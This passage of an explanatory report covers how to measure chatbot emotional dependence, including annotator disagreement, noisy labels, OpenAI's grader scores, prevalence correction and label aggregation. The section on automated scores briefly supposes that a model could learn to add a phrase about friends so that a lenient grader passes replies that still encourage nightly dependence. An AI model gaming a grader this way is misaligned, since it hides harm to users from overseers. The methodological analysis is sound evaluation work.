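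A language model trained on these consensus labels reached an F1 of only 0.46, yet Kucharski found that it matched the consensus better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski argues that such a model learns, at best, the researchers' rule for combining votes. The model did poorly on other emotion datasets until the researchers also trained it on labels from those datasets. Outperforming most annotators is therefore weak evidence that the model understands emotions, though it may be very good evidence that the model has learned what this panel tends to agree on.

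### What noisy labels do to training

Random label errors matter less in training than in testing, because a classifier learns from many similar conversations. If 15% of the labels on a certain kind of conversation are wrong at random, 85% are still right, and a classifier that learns the more common answer learns the correct one. With one relevant example, it would have a 15% chance of learning the wrong answer. With five, the chance falls to 2.7%, by the same majority-vote calculation as before, but with each vote coming from a different conversation.

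Random errors at this rate make every real difference between two groups of conversations look only 70% as large, so the developer needs more data to detect it. For example, a developer might want to find out whether nightly users are dependent slightly more often than weekly ones. If roughly half of each group were dependent, this would take about twice as many labelled users as with perfect labels. If only about a tenth were, it would take nearly four times as many.

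More data cannot remove a consistent bias. If the five annotators from the birthday-dinner example each label a fifth of a training set by their own standards, 60% of the conversations like the man's will be labeled "yes". A classifier that gives the more common answer will label all of them "yes", and more data from the same five people will only reinforce this. If one of the three who answered "yes" is then replaced by someone who agrees with the two who answered "no", the next version will label them all "no", even though neither the codebook nor the users have changed.

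When annotators apply different thresholds, a classifier can learn a standard that none of them holds. Richie and colleagues gave one simulated annotator a lower threshold for "yes" than the other, and the model learned a threshold roughly halfway between. The model's threshold was closer to each annotator's than theirs were to each other, so its advantage over human agreement grew as their thresholds moved apart. A developer might mistake that growing advantage for success. The halfway point also depended on each annotator having labelled half of the training items. If the stricter annotator had labelled most of them, the model would have been stricter.

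Some annotation errors seem random but follow a pattern. Tired annotators might skim long transcripts and miss signs of dependence near the end. A classifier trained on their labels could then learn that long conversations are usually harmless, which is a problem when the heaviest users have the longest conversations.

Missing information is another difficulty, because annotators may read a whole transcript while a detector sees only a few messages. In their hardest simulations, Richie and colleagues hid a factor from the model that had half as much weight in the annotators' decisions as the factor it could see. The model still outperformed human agreement in eight of nine settings when its answers had no added noise. Hidden information may matter much more for emotional dependence, which may show only over several weeks.

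### Rescoring toxicity classifiers

In 2021, the best published model for detecting toxic comments in a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, had a ROC AUC of 0.95. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined how classifiers score when their predictions are compared with individual annotators' labels instead of the combined label.

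The first step was to separate slips from settled opinions. The 1.8 million comments, each rated by four to ten people, included about 100,000 repeat ratings, in which someone had rated the same comment more than once. If annotators depart from their usual answer with probability f, they will contradict themselves 2f(1 − f) of the time. Among comments that 55 to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of 17.6%. Removing slips at that rate turns a vote of 60 to 40 into roughly 65 to 35, so most of the people who voted in the minority did hold that view.

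Gordon and colleagues then trained a popular type of model on the Jigsaw data and scored it both ways.

| Measure | Against the combined label | Against individual annotators |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |

The fall in ROC AUC from 0.973 to 0.726 is the best-known result, but disagreement may not explain all of it. The 0.973 must come from graded scores, because yes-or-no answers with a recall of 0.827 can't have a ROC AUC above 0.914. Yes-or-no answers with the lower recall would produce a ROC AUC of about 0.726 if around a tenth of the labels were toxic. Part of the fall may therefore come from replacing graded scores with yes-or-no answers. The fall in recall is easier to interpret because both figures describe decisions at the same cut-off.

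Recall is low because many of the people who find a comment toxic are in the minority. Take 100 comments, of which 10 seem toxic to 80% of people and 90 seem toxic to 10%. A typical annotator would call 17 of them toxic, 8 from the first group and 9 from the second. A classifier that always sides with the majority flags only the first group, so it catches 8 of the 17, a recall of 47%. Gordon and colleagues calculated that on the Jigsaw data, even a classifier that always gave the majority's answer had a recall of only 0.494. This limit comes from the labels, so a newer model than theirs would face much the same difficulty on that dataset if it gave one answer for everybody.

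The limit varied greatly between tasks. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would match individual annotators 99.7% of the time on which meaning of a word a sentence used, and 91.1% on what a small photograph showed. The figure was 79.5% for adult content on web pages and 62.6% for the credibility of news articles. The limit for emotional dependence is probably closer to the last two, because judging it also depends on people's standards.

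The figures are less certain than their three decimal places imply. Many datasets contain no repeat ratings, so the researchers also estimated slips from patterns across annotators. On the Jigsaw data, this second method raised the limit on recall from 0.494 to 0.623. When they tested their main method on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times, it closed only 27.4% of the gap between measured accuracy and the value based on those annotators' usual answers.

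Gordon and colleagues think much of the disagreement in tasks like labeling harassment can't be reduced, because people dispute what counts as harassment. Their method can't establish this, because it can't distinguish an annotator's settled opinion from a consistent misreading of the instructions.

### OpenAI's automated scores

OpenAI's automated test for emotional reliance scores ChatGPT by the share of its replies that the grading model doesn't flag as breaking company policy. The formula for expected scores still applies if a is the share of replies that comply and r is the grader's accuracy. The score rose from 0.507 in August 2025 to 0.976 in October. A grader that failed 15% of good replies could not have reported 0.976, so this grader must fail a smaller share of them.

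The grader could still be too lenient. If it passed every good reply and 40% of the bad ones, the true compliance rate would be 96% for the October model and 18% for the August model. The share of bad replies in October would then be 4% instead of 2.4%, but the improvement would be larger than the published one. Equal leniency towards both models therefore can't explain the rise. Leniency towards only the new model could explain it, for example if that model had learned to add a sentence about the value of friends that led the grader to pass replies that still encouraged the user to come back every night.

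Bad replies fell by 95% on the automated test, but clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a 42% reduction. Across all the mental health problems that the update covered, OpenAI put the reduction in unsatisfactory replies at 65 to 80%. The three figures involve different conversations and comparisons, so they don't contradict one another.

Clinicians' own errors could also explain some of the gap. If bad replies really fell from 30% to 2%, clinicians who were right 85% of the time would report a fall from 36% to 16.4%, so a true reduction of 93% would look like one of 54%.

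OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, which helps explain the low starting score. The score on the other new test, for psychosis and similar problems, rose from 0.273 to 0.926. The same update changed scores on most of the established tests much less. Threatening harassment went from 0.653 to 0.706, and extremism slipped from 0.933 to 0.925. OpenAI had worked specifically on emotional reliance and mental health, so one would expect larger gains there. Those gains don't measure how often ChatGPT encourages dependence in ordinary use.

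A high score means replies seldom break the policy's rules as the grader interprets them. A chatbot that told every lonely user it couldn't discuss feelings would score very well, though few clinicians would call its replies desirable. The score also doesn't measure whether users become less dependent.

Changes in testing also make scores hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare its results with those in earlier reports. The difference between a GPT-6 score and the 0.976 from October 2025 is therefore not a reliable measure of progress. Within the new report, Astra did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety category.

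OpenAI applies a stricter standard for emotional reliance to users under 18. It trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The same affectionate reply could therefore pass for an adult and fail for a 16-year-old, because of a value judgment the company has written into the rule. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including emotional reliance, but the largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on and the main tests without system-level safeguards, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

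Common Sense Media, an outside group, reached a much harsher verdict about a month later. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group tested the teenage version of ChatGPT and found that it failed in five key areas. Both this finding and OpenAI's results can be true, since a model can improve on its predecessor in every category and still fall short of someone else's standard. A company's score against its own policy therefore can't settle whether a product is safe enough.

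### When a few points mean something

Twenty test conversations would have been enough to rule out luck as the explanation for the rise from 0.507 to 0.976, but smaller changes need many more. For two models that both score around 95%, chance can easily produce a gap of six points with 100 conversations each, 2.7 points with 500, or 1.4 points with 2,000. These margins assume that each model is tested on separate conversations. Testing both on the same conversations usually narrows the margins, because neither model can then get an easier set.

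OpenAI reports emotional-reliance scores of 0.72 for its Advanced Voice Mode, 0.91 for GPT-Live-1 and 0.89 for the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini in a test of voice models on invented prompts. The 19-point gain from Advanced Voice Mode to GPT-Live-1 is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test was tiny. It would take about 1,700 prompts for each model to distinguish the two-point gap between the new models from chance.

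A change in the grader can shift scores even on a large test. If an updated grader passes an extra 3% of replies, every model's score rises by three points even though no model has improved. A developer can check for this by running the old and new graders on the same old replies.

When a model scores close to 100%, the grader's mistakes can also outnumber the model's. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good replies, a model that scores 97% gives about one bad reply in a hundred, and two of every three failures are false alarms. Raising the score to 98% might then mean fixing the last bad replies or teaching the model to avoid harmless phrases that the grader wrongly penalizes. Someone would have to read the failed replies to find out which.

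Clinicians can check whether a small gain is visible to people, but they would have to read many replies. To distinguish a model with 95% good replies from one with 90%, a developer would need about 210 replies from each model if the labels had no errors, and about 1,010 from each if the clinicians were right only 85% of the time.

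## Counting rare cases with disputed labels

Companies also use classifiers to estimate how many of their users may be emotionally dependent. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer estimated that this was 1.2 million people. Nguyen and colleagues found at least one of their 14 behaviours in 63.2% of transcripts from companion apps and in 9.8% of users' messages. These percentages are hundreds of times higher than OpenAI's, but the two teams studied different people and counted different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

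### Who and what gets counted

OpenAI's estimate covers everyone who used ChatGPT that week for any purpose, while the people who donated chats to Nguyen and colleagues had all chosen a companion app. Suppose that 1% of ChatGPT's users treated it as a companion and resembled those donors. The code for emotional dependence appeared in 14% of the donated transcripts, so about 0.14% of all ChatGPT users would show it, which is close to OpenAI's figure. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows that the difference in population could explain most of the gap.

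The definitions also differ. The 63.2% includes people who merely tell a chatbot about a family quarrel, and narrower definitions give very different results for the same 114 transcripts.

| What counts | Share of transcripts | Share of user messages |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 14 behaviours | 63.2% | 9.8% |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 50.9% | 3.6% |
| Emotional dependence | 14.0% | 1.4% |
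| Exclusivity claims | 4.4% | 0.13% |
| Compulsive return | 0.9% | 0.01% |

The share of messages is always lower here than the share of transcripts, because one message is enough for a whole transcript to count. The share of users also depends on the period measured. If 0.15% of users show signs of attachment each week, the yearly figure could range from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week. OpenAI doesn't say which is closer to the truth.

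Surveys count people over longer periods, so they usually produce larger numbers. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of the young people surveyed had at some time asked a chatbot for mental health advice. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection. Both figures could be right if many people ask occasionally and use chatbots mostly for other things.

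Asking the same people about dependence in two ways can give conflicting results. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults who called themselves dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the statements in a published dependence scale. Counting only those who agreed with the scale would miss many people who consider themselves dependent.

### Two definitions of a mental health conversation

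*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the estimated share of mental health conversations depends on the definition. A language model scored 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. A conservative definition required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 0.21% of the conversations met it. An expansive definition included conversations that only touched on mental health, and 4.90% met it. With the same conversations and classifier, the second estimate was 23 times the first.

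McBain and colleagues recommend reporting crises, requests framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional or interpersonal conversations as three separate tiers. They place emotional dependence in the broadest tier, where people are most likely to disagree about what belongs.

A severity scale has a similar advantage, because readers who think moderate attachment is harmless can ignore that level. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for attachment and, separately, for dependency, each from "none" to "severe". "You understand me better than anyone" is an example of moderate attachment, and "I don't know who I am without you" is an example of severe attachment. Severe attachment occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000, but in fewer than one in 300.

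The ratings are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a person's. But on a four-level scale, even a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 0.15% of users are dependent, and that a classifier has a recall (called sensitivity in epidemiology) of 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-dependent users it correctly leaves unflagged, is 99%. Among a million users, 1,500 are dependent, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people.

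| Among a million users | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent users flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Other users flagged | 9,985 | 999 | 100 |
| Share of all users flagged | 1.13% | 0.23% | 0.14% |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% | 93% |

A company that simply counted flags from a classifier with 99% specificity would overestimate dependence more than sevenfold. Better recall would hardly help, because only 13% of the flags would be right even if the classifier caught every dependent user.

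*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles this. When tuning its labelling model, Pinterest prioritises fewer false alarms over higher recall. The model's false alarms were usually borderline cases and rarely harmless content. For emotional dependence, many false alarms would probably involve people like the man who missed the birthday dinner, whom some annotators would call dependent.

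### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can work back from the share of users flagged to the share who are dependent. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For a classifier with 90% recall and 99% specificity that flags 1.13% of cases, the corrected rate is (0.0113 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when one language model grades another.

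The corrected estimate depends heavily on the specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%.

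The formula can give a negative prevalence. McBain and colleagues report a recall of 87% and a specificity of 95%, from a check of 370 conversations. With a 5% false alarm rate, about 5% of conversations would be flagged even if there were no real cases, so correcting their 4.90% gives about −0.1%. Some researchers set such results to zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review. That hides a useful warning that the error rates may not apply to the data.

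That may have happened here. The published figures imply that about 10% of the 370 conversations concerned mental health and that the classifier flagged about 14% of the 370, far more than the 4.90% it flagged in the full dataset. The human reviewers may have used a definition even broader than the expansive one. Either way, the result doesn't show that nobody discusses mental health with ChatGPT.

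OpenAI's announcement gives neither error rate, and doesn't say whether the 0.15% is already corrected. If it is simply the share of users flagged, and recall is 90%, the true figure could be any of these:

| Specificity | Corrected prevalence | Users, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17% | 1.3 million |
| 99.99% | 0.16% | 1.2 million |
| 99.95% | 0.11% | 890,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 440,000 |
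| 99.85% | 0 | 0 |

To tell these rows apart, OpenAI would have to measure specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Checking 2,000 non-dependent users and finding no false alarms would show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.15%, which would not rule out the bottom row.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that the error rates must also use the same unit as the estimate. False alarms add up over many messages, so a classifier that wrongly flags one message in 10,000 could wrongly flag about 0.2% of people who send 20 messages a week, which is more than OpenAI's estimate.

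### When specificity itself is disputed

A bigger validation sample can reduce these uncertainties, but it can't settle a disagreement about who is dependent. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines specificity as a test's performance on samples known with certainty to be free of disease. A laboratory can check a rapid HIV test against a better one, but there is no better test for whether a man who prefers a chatbot to his friends is dependent.

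Suppose a classifier flags 1,500 of a million users, and two panels of annotators review the same million. One panel thinks preferring a chatbot to people is a problem in itself, while the other wants evidence of harm.

| | Preference is enough | Harm is required |
|---|---|---|
| Users the panel calls dependent | 1,500 | 400 |
| Flags the panel confirms | 1,200 | 300 |
| Recall | 80% | 75% |
| Specificity | 99.97% | 99.88% |
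| Corrected prevalence | 0.15% | 0.04% |

The arithmetic is correct for both panels, and each panel's estimate is the prevalence implied by its own standard. The formula can correct for the classifier's departures from a standard, but it can't be used to decide which standard is right. A clearer codebook could bring the estimates together if the panels had only read the rule differently. But if they disagree about whether the preference is bad, the company should publish both estimates instead of averaging them.

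### From a benchmark to ordinary conversations

Benchmark precision also has to be adjusted for prevalence. The best detector of emotional dependence that Nguyen and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.784 on data with one positive message for every four negatives.

For simplicity, take both precision and recall to be 0.784. (They were 0.793 and 0.775.) For every 100 positives, the detector finds 78.4 and raises 21.6 false alarms among 400 negatives, a false alarm rate of 5.4%. Now apply the same rates to the full data, in which only 1.4% of user messages were positive:

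precision = (0.014 × 0.784) / (0.014 × 0.784 + 0.986 × 0.054) = 0.17

The same detector, with the same recall, would flag 6.4% of messages, about four and a half times the true share. Only about one in six of those flags would be correct.

This calculation assumes that the detector is equally likely to raise a false alarm on any negative message, which is probably too pessimistic. Half the negatives in the test were hard, meaning they showed one of the other 13 behaviours, but such messages make up only about 8.5% of the negatives in the full data. If every false alarm came from a hard negative, the overall false alarm rate would fall to about 0.9%, and precision would be 55%. Precision is probably between 17% and 55%, and separate error rates for hard and easy negatives would narrow the range.

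Both figures also assume that the reference labels are right and the detector would do equally well on new users. It might not on ChatGPT, where people write about different things. If 0.03% of messages there were positive and the false alarm rate were still 5.4%, only about one flag in 230 would be right. A company would be better off testing the detector on a random sample of its own traffic, though the sample would have to be very large to contain many positives.

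Dobi and colleagues address this problem by choosing items for labelling partly by a risk score, so that the sample contains more violations, and then weighting each item to correct for its chance of selection. A developer could sample conversations the same way without inflating the estimate, as long as every conversation had some chance of selection.

### What a new codebook does to a trend

Suppose a company reports a prevalence of 0.15% in June, revises its codebook, and reports 0.21% in July. It can relabel the June sample with the July codebook to find out how much of the increase comes from the new rules. If the June figure rises to 0.19%, the revision accounts for 0.04 percentage points of the increase, and at most 0.02 points could reflect a change in users. Even those 0.02 points could be due to chance unless each month's random sample included about 380,000 users.

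A company can relabel old conversations only if it has kept them, and keeping such private conversations puts users' privacy at risk. It also needs to know which rules each label was based on. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, tie every label to a fixed version of the policy, and test people and models against a set of expert-labelled examples. Testing a model repeatedly on the same version of that set can show whether its labelling has drifted.

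If the revision only settles an unclear case, such as whether a fictional character's words count, the relabelled series can replace the old one. If it changes the company's view of what is harmful, the old and new series measure different things, so readers need to see both.

A trend can mislead even when the codebook stays the same. Sharma and colleagues looked at Claude conversations that users had submitted feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions became more common, as did warning signs such as attachment. But the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude's users had changed or only the kind of user who sends feedback.

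A growing user base causes a similar problem. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the number of attached users had stayed at 1.2 million, their share would have fallen from 0.15% to 0.13% without anyone becoming less attached.

The classifier's error rates may change when the chatbot changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them could make the better model look worse. A developer comparing an old chatbot with a new one should therefore check the classifier against human labels for both chatbots.

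To let readers judge an estimate of emotional dependence, a company would need to publish:

- the definition, with borderline examples and the version of the codebook;
- the unit and the period, such as users per week;
- who was in the sample, how large it was and which conversations the company left out;
- the share flagged, before and after any correction;
- the classifier's error rates in that unit, and how many ordinary cases the company checked to measure them;
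- how often annotators disagreed, and the estimate under a stricter and a looser standard.

OpenAI's announcement gives the units, the period and an example of what the company considers concerning. It also says the estimates may change materially as OpenAI's methods and users change. But it doesn't give the sample size, the classifier's error rates or the full definition, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 0.15% would still be counted under a different standard.

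## What can serve as ground truth when annotators disagree

The five annotators in the birthday-dinner example voted three to two that the man is emotionally dependent on his chatbot. A developer who wants to train or test a classifier on his conversation has to turn those votes into a target for the classifier's output. The target could be "yes", "no", 60%, or the five separate answers. The right choice depends partly on what the developer asked the annotators.

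### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive labelling, in which they give their own opinions. If annotators disagree when applying a rule, someone has misapplied it or the rule is unclear, and the developer should find out which. If they disagree when giving opinions, both answers may be valid, and the split is a finding about what people believe.

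To show the difference, the researchers asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does the post meet the criteria? Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

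Judging by the figures, all three groups used the two labels in similar proportions, so prevalence doesn't explain the higher kappa. The detailed guidelines made people answer alike, though the experiment didn't test whether they agreed with the guidelines. The control group is the most instructive for a safety team because its members were given a definition and told to apply it, yet they disagreed as much as people giving their personal opinions, and about much the same posts.

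The rule in the birthday-dinner example resembles the control group's. Annotators are to answer yes if the man's reliance "has become a problem", but they must decide for themselves what a problem is. The annotator who wanted more evidence than one missed dinner was trying to apply the rule, while the one who thinks anybody who prefers a machine has a problem was giving an opinion. The rule mixes these two tasks, so some annotators held back their own views and others didn't. A developer therefore can't use the three-to-two vote to measure either what people think of the man or how clear the rule is.

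### Reducing five votes to one label

Majority vote gives "yes". Voting cancels out occasional mistakes, but where annotators hold different views, it shows only which view is more common, and a small panel is unreliable even for that. If 40% of all possible annotators would call the man dependent, a randomly chosen panel of five would return a majority "yes" 32% of the time.

An expert adjudicator, such as a senior psychiatrist, could read the conversation, hear both sides and decide. This gives one label, ideally with a reason that the developer can add to the codebook. It suits disputes that expertise can settle, such as whether one missed dinner is clinically significant. Jafari and colleagues object that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists. They add that choosing psychiatrists lets them define a good answer, when patients, carers and peer support workers might judge differently.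 An adjudicator can still usefully decide what the rule will be, as long as nobody presents that decision as the discovery of a correct answer.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight annotators by their estimated reliability. The method starts with provisional labels, such as those from a majority vote. It compares each annotator's answers with these labels to estimate how often that person says "yes" to real cases and how often to other cases. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

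Suppose the program estimates that 30% of the users in the dataset are dependent. The three annotators who answered yes about the man turn out to say yes to 90% of dependent users but also to 40% of the others. The two who answered no say yes to 80% of dependent users and to only 5% of the others. The odds that the man is dependent are then

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.4)³ × (0.2 / 0.95)² = 0.22,

which is a probability of about 18%. The output is "no", despite three votes out of five for "yes", because these three say yes so readily that their votes mean little.

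The method assumes that every conversation has a true label and that annotators' mistakes are unrelated. Both assumptions fail when annotators disagree about values. If most of the panel thinks that preferring a machine is a problem in itself, the provisional labels for users with that preference will mostly be "yes". The method will then treat the dissenters' answers as missed cases and give those annotators less weight on every other conversation too. It also counts three annotators who share an opinion as three independent pieces of evidence.

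The last way to get a single label is to let the policy's owner choose it. A company that sees nothing wrong with the man's preference can label his case "no" and write the reason into its codebook. OpenAI did much the same when it judged ChatGPT's replies "under our taxonomies". Using such labels means assuming that the owner's rules are good, and the method fails whenever a conversation raises a question the owner hasn't considered.

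### Keeping the disagreement

A soft label for the man's conversation is 60% "yes" and 40% "no". A classifier trained on soft labels learns to predict how people would split their votes, so it can treat his conversation differently from one on which all five agreed. This assumes that the panel resembles the people whose views matter and that its votes are mostly considered opinions, since the percentage also counts votes cast by mistake.

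Five votes also give only a rough estimate of the percentage of all possible annotators who would answer yes. If three out of five say yes, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. With 60 out of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 70%. According to Röttger and colleagues, capturing a representative range of beliefs takes dozens of annotators per item, if not hundreds. One study they cite collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

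A soft label, like an average of clinicians' scores, may not match any individual's judgment. If three of five annotators answer "yes", the label is 60% whether all five are certain or all five are wavering. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking annotators for every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set. Suppose the three who answered "yes" would reject "no". If the other two would accept either answer, all five find "yes" reasonable, but if those two would accept only "no", just three do. Making annotators choose one answer hides this difference, and a "maybe" option for those who find both answers reasonable would reveal it with little extra work.

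A model can also predict each annotator's label separately. For the man's conversation, it might predict three yeses and two noes from named annotators, so the developer can see who would object to a decision. This approach needs many earlier labels from each person and assumes that their standards stay the same. It can't predict labels for an annotator who wasn't in the training data, and someone still has to decide what to do with five conflicting predictions.

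With jury learning, the developer makes that decision openly. As Röttger and colleagues describe it, a model predicts how a group of annotators with specified characteristics would judge a text. Suppose it predicts that 35% of people who live alone and 65% of people who live with others would call the man dependent. A jury of nine people who live alone and three who live with others would average 42.5% and lean towards "no". With the proportions reversed, it would average 57.5% and lean towards "yes". The output therefore depends on whom the developer puts on the jury, and no statistical test can show which jury is right.

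Every panel of annotators reflects a choice about whose views count, though some people see this as a weakness of jury learning in particular. A company that hires whoever is available makes that choice too, without having to explain it. The more practical difficulty is that demographic traits explained little of the disagreement in the safety and offensiveness studies described earlier, so the labels from a jury chosen by age or household could still depend mostly on individual quirks. Jurors' views on AI companionship would probably predict their labels better, but a developer who selected jurors by those views could get almost any answer.

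### Writing a rubric for each conversation

A developer who mainly wants to know whether the chatbot responded well may not need a label for the man. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, for grading AI replies in realistic conversations. OpenAI thought earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria. The experts came from 22 countries, and the invented users include teenagers, adults and carers.

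An invented rubric for the man's conversation shows how weighted criteria work. A reply earns 4 points for encouraging him to see his friend and 4 for asking about his belief that people get tired of him, and loses 6 if it suggests that a chatbot is better company. The chatbot told him that it enjoyed their talks and hoped he would see his friend soon, which earns 4 of 8 points, or 50%. All five annotators might accept this rubric, including the two who don't think he is dependent, because they can want a chatbot to ask a kind question without believing that anything is wrong.

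Such a rubric depends on experts agreeing more about good replies than about users. Where they don't, they will disagree about how to weight the items. A clinician who thinks the man's belief about himself matters most might give 6 points for asking about it and 2 for mentioning the friend, and the same reply would then score 25%. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models on 809 measures of how they affect people and found that the models' rankings changed with the weighting.

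Researchers also tend to use majority votes at later stages. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked their automated grader against the majority rating of experts, and the two agreed in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier general health benchmark, has a "Consensus" version that, according to AiNews, keeps a criterion only if a majority of physicians considered it appropriate for the example. This makes the scores more dependable, but a rubric filtered this way would not cover the questions on which clinicians are divided, which may be the important ones for emotional dependence.

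### Removing disagreement or recording it

The strongest recent evidence for treating disagreement as a defect comes from Cisco, which sells systems that filter AI conversations. Its customers need to know exactly what a filter detects and to get the same decision on the same case from month to month. Cisco's researchers therefore defined each type of harm in a document of more than 300 lines, with a flowchart, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. An expert decides what the category should mean. Language models draft the document, find conversations that they label differently, and propose changes to the ambiguous sentence. The expert accepts or rejects each change.

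The researchers tested definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Two leading models disagreed on up to 66 conversations in 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition, but on fewer than three when given the long one. Three models that read the long definition also agreed unanimously more often than three people who read it. Cisco's explanation is that people can't hold 300 lines in mind, so they fall back on intuition and remembered rules of thumb, whereas a model rereads the whole text every time.

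A written rule also makes the value judgement visible so that people can challenge it, an advantage that Röttger and colleagues stress. For example, the company could settle the man's label with a rule that preferring the chatbot doesn't count as dependence unless the user has lost something by it. If the company published the rule, anyone who disliked it could argue against it, whereas a majority vote would leave them no rule to dispute.

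But the models' agreement doesn't show that the definitions are right, and the expert who approves the changes labels no conversations by hand. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells an example about researchers who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a crime fighter, which few viewers would have done.

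Kraus and Kroll, who also work at Cisco, argue for keeping some disagreement. They sort labelling tasks by how much the answer depends on the annotator. In the man's case, this separates three questions. The text shows directly whether he mentions missing a dinner, so a wrong answer is a mistake. Deciding whether he uses the chatbot for comfort takes interpretation, but guidelines can define this fairly well. Deciding whether his habit is a problem draws on each annotator's own beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll expect reasonable people to disagree. They think forcing agreement on such a question discards what the developer wanted to learn, which is how users would see it.

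Keeping the individual votes also has practical advantages. A developer who stores all five can work out the majority at any time, try another rule for combining them, or check whether one annotator has misunderstood the task, none of which is possible with only a stored "yes". However, Kraus and Kroll reject the view that all answers to a subjective question are equally valid, because some are careless. They recommend practice rounds and short tasks to reduce mistakes before the votes are interpreted.

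The two positions suit different stages of the work, so they conflict less than they seem to. Before a company writes its rule, it needs to know what people think, and it can learn from a descriptive survey that two people in five see nothing wrong with the man's evenings. Once it has a rule, it needs annotators and models that apply it consistently, and disagreement at that stage is usually a defect. A company makes a mistake if it skips the survey, or if it treats annotators' agreement when applying the rule as proof that people accept it.

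### Scoring a prediction against a split vote

If the reference for the man's conversation is 60% "yes", a classifier that outputs its own percentage, q, needs a score for how close it came. The traditional measure is cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving a low probability to answers that people actually chose:

cross-entropy = −[0.6 × ln(q) + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)]

| Predicted share of "yes" | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Gap from 60% | Matches the majority label |
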